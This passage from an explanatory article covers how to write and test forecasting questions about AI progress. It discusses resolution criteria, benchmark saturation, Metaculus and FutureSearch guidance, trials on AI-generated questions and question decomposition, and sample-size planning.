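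*Systematizing Epistemics* describes another way to keep rules short, which is to state the general principle and set up a procedure for deciding the details later. For FrontierMath, the principle might be "corrections to the test should count, but a harder test should not". This works only if forecasters trust the judge, and it makes offering large prizes riskier.

Finally, the benchmarks that are easiest to score may saturate first. Automatic grading makes a question easy to resolve, but it gives developers a clear target. Manifold's traders gave a 98.9% chance of a score of at least 80% even on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. Combining many benchmarks in an index delays saturation, but a change to the index can change what its scores mean. If that happens, the rules of Manifold's index market let the judge adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous.

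### What the guides recommend and what trials found

Metaculus tells writers to imagine giving the question to a clairvoyant. If someone who could see the future still couldn't say whether the event had happened, the criteria need more work. Its guide gives the example of whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", which fails this test because nobody has defined how to tell one type of goal from another. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

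FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of its AI forecasters, makes a similar point with the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. The company's tool takes the criteria, deadline and background as separate entries.

The guides don't fully resolve how to handle corrected benchmark scores. Metaculus assumes that a question concerns the "true answer" unless its author says otherwise, and treats the named source as a way of finding it. But if Epoch AI reports 79% and later raises it to 81% after finding a grading error, forecasters need to know which figure counts. The question should therefore state whether later corrections can change the outcome, and until when.

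*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this kind of advice. AI agents wrote 14,073 questions, and other agents checked whether each one was clear, worth forecasting and possible to resolve. After filtering and removing duplicates, 1,499 remained.

An expert then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and judged that three should be annulled, two because the named source didn't publish the necessary data and one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, but the margin of error, from 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate. The questions were mostly about policy and current affairs over less than three months. Bosse and colleagues also didn't compare forecasts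 on filtered and unfiltered questions, so the result doesn't show that clearer questions lead to better forecasts.

The same team tested whether breaking a question into parts helps. For each of 500 of the questions, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions, researched them and gave the answers to the AI forecaster. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Part of the gain may come from the additional research, which took place two days later. Human forecasters may benefit more or less than the AI did.

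Another trial tested how to choose topics. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about the risk of human extinction from AI, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how much knowing each outcome would change their own view of that risk.

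Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. McCaslin and colleagues caution that the sample was small and the method took a lot of work. The trial also didn't measure accuracy, and questions that would change people's minds may be harder to forecast than popular ones.

### A question set that can be tested later

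To find out which features predict large misses, organizers need to plan the whole set of questions before collecting any forecasts. They should record each question's type, horizon, starting score, answer format and starting figure. Two people who won't forecast should separately rate how clear each question's criteria are. Organizers should keep some of the questions with low ratings, labeled as experimental, so they can later test whether unclear criteria predict large misses.

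Question features should vary independently. For example, organizers could write questions due in 4, 12 and 24 months for each type of quantity, with similar numbers of forecasters for each. They could draw benchmarks at random from a public list, including old ones whose scores hardly change. If they choose only benchmarks that people are excited about, the results may not apply to other benchmarks.

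The set of questions has to be large. Suppose the true rate of large misses is 20% for one kind of question and 40% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 81 independent questions of each kind, or 162 in total. If the questions come in groups of five about the same development, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the study needs about three times as many. Covering more benchmarks is therefore more useful than asking about the same ones repeatedly.

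Some features are easier to test by randomly assigning forecasters to different versions of the same question. Researchers could show a trend line to only half of them, or ask half for a date and half for a probability. Both groups would forecast the same outcome, so a difference between them couldn't come from one group having harder questions. The experiment would still need many questions, because a trend line that helps forecasters when progress is steady may mislead them when scores jump.

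Organizers should publish every annulled question with its final forecast and the reason for annulling it. Analysts could then calculate how the crowd would have scored under either outcome and check whether some types of question were annulled more often.

They should also store every individual forecast with its date, including forecasts people later revise. In the 2025 survey, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ranked 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3. The overall ranking compared him with people who had seen important news he hadn't. Dated forecasts would let analysts correct for this and test whether outdated entries make crowd forecasts worse.
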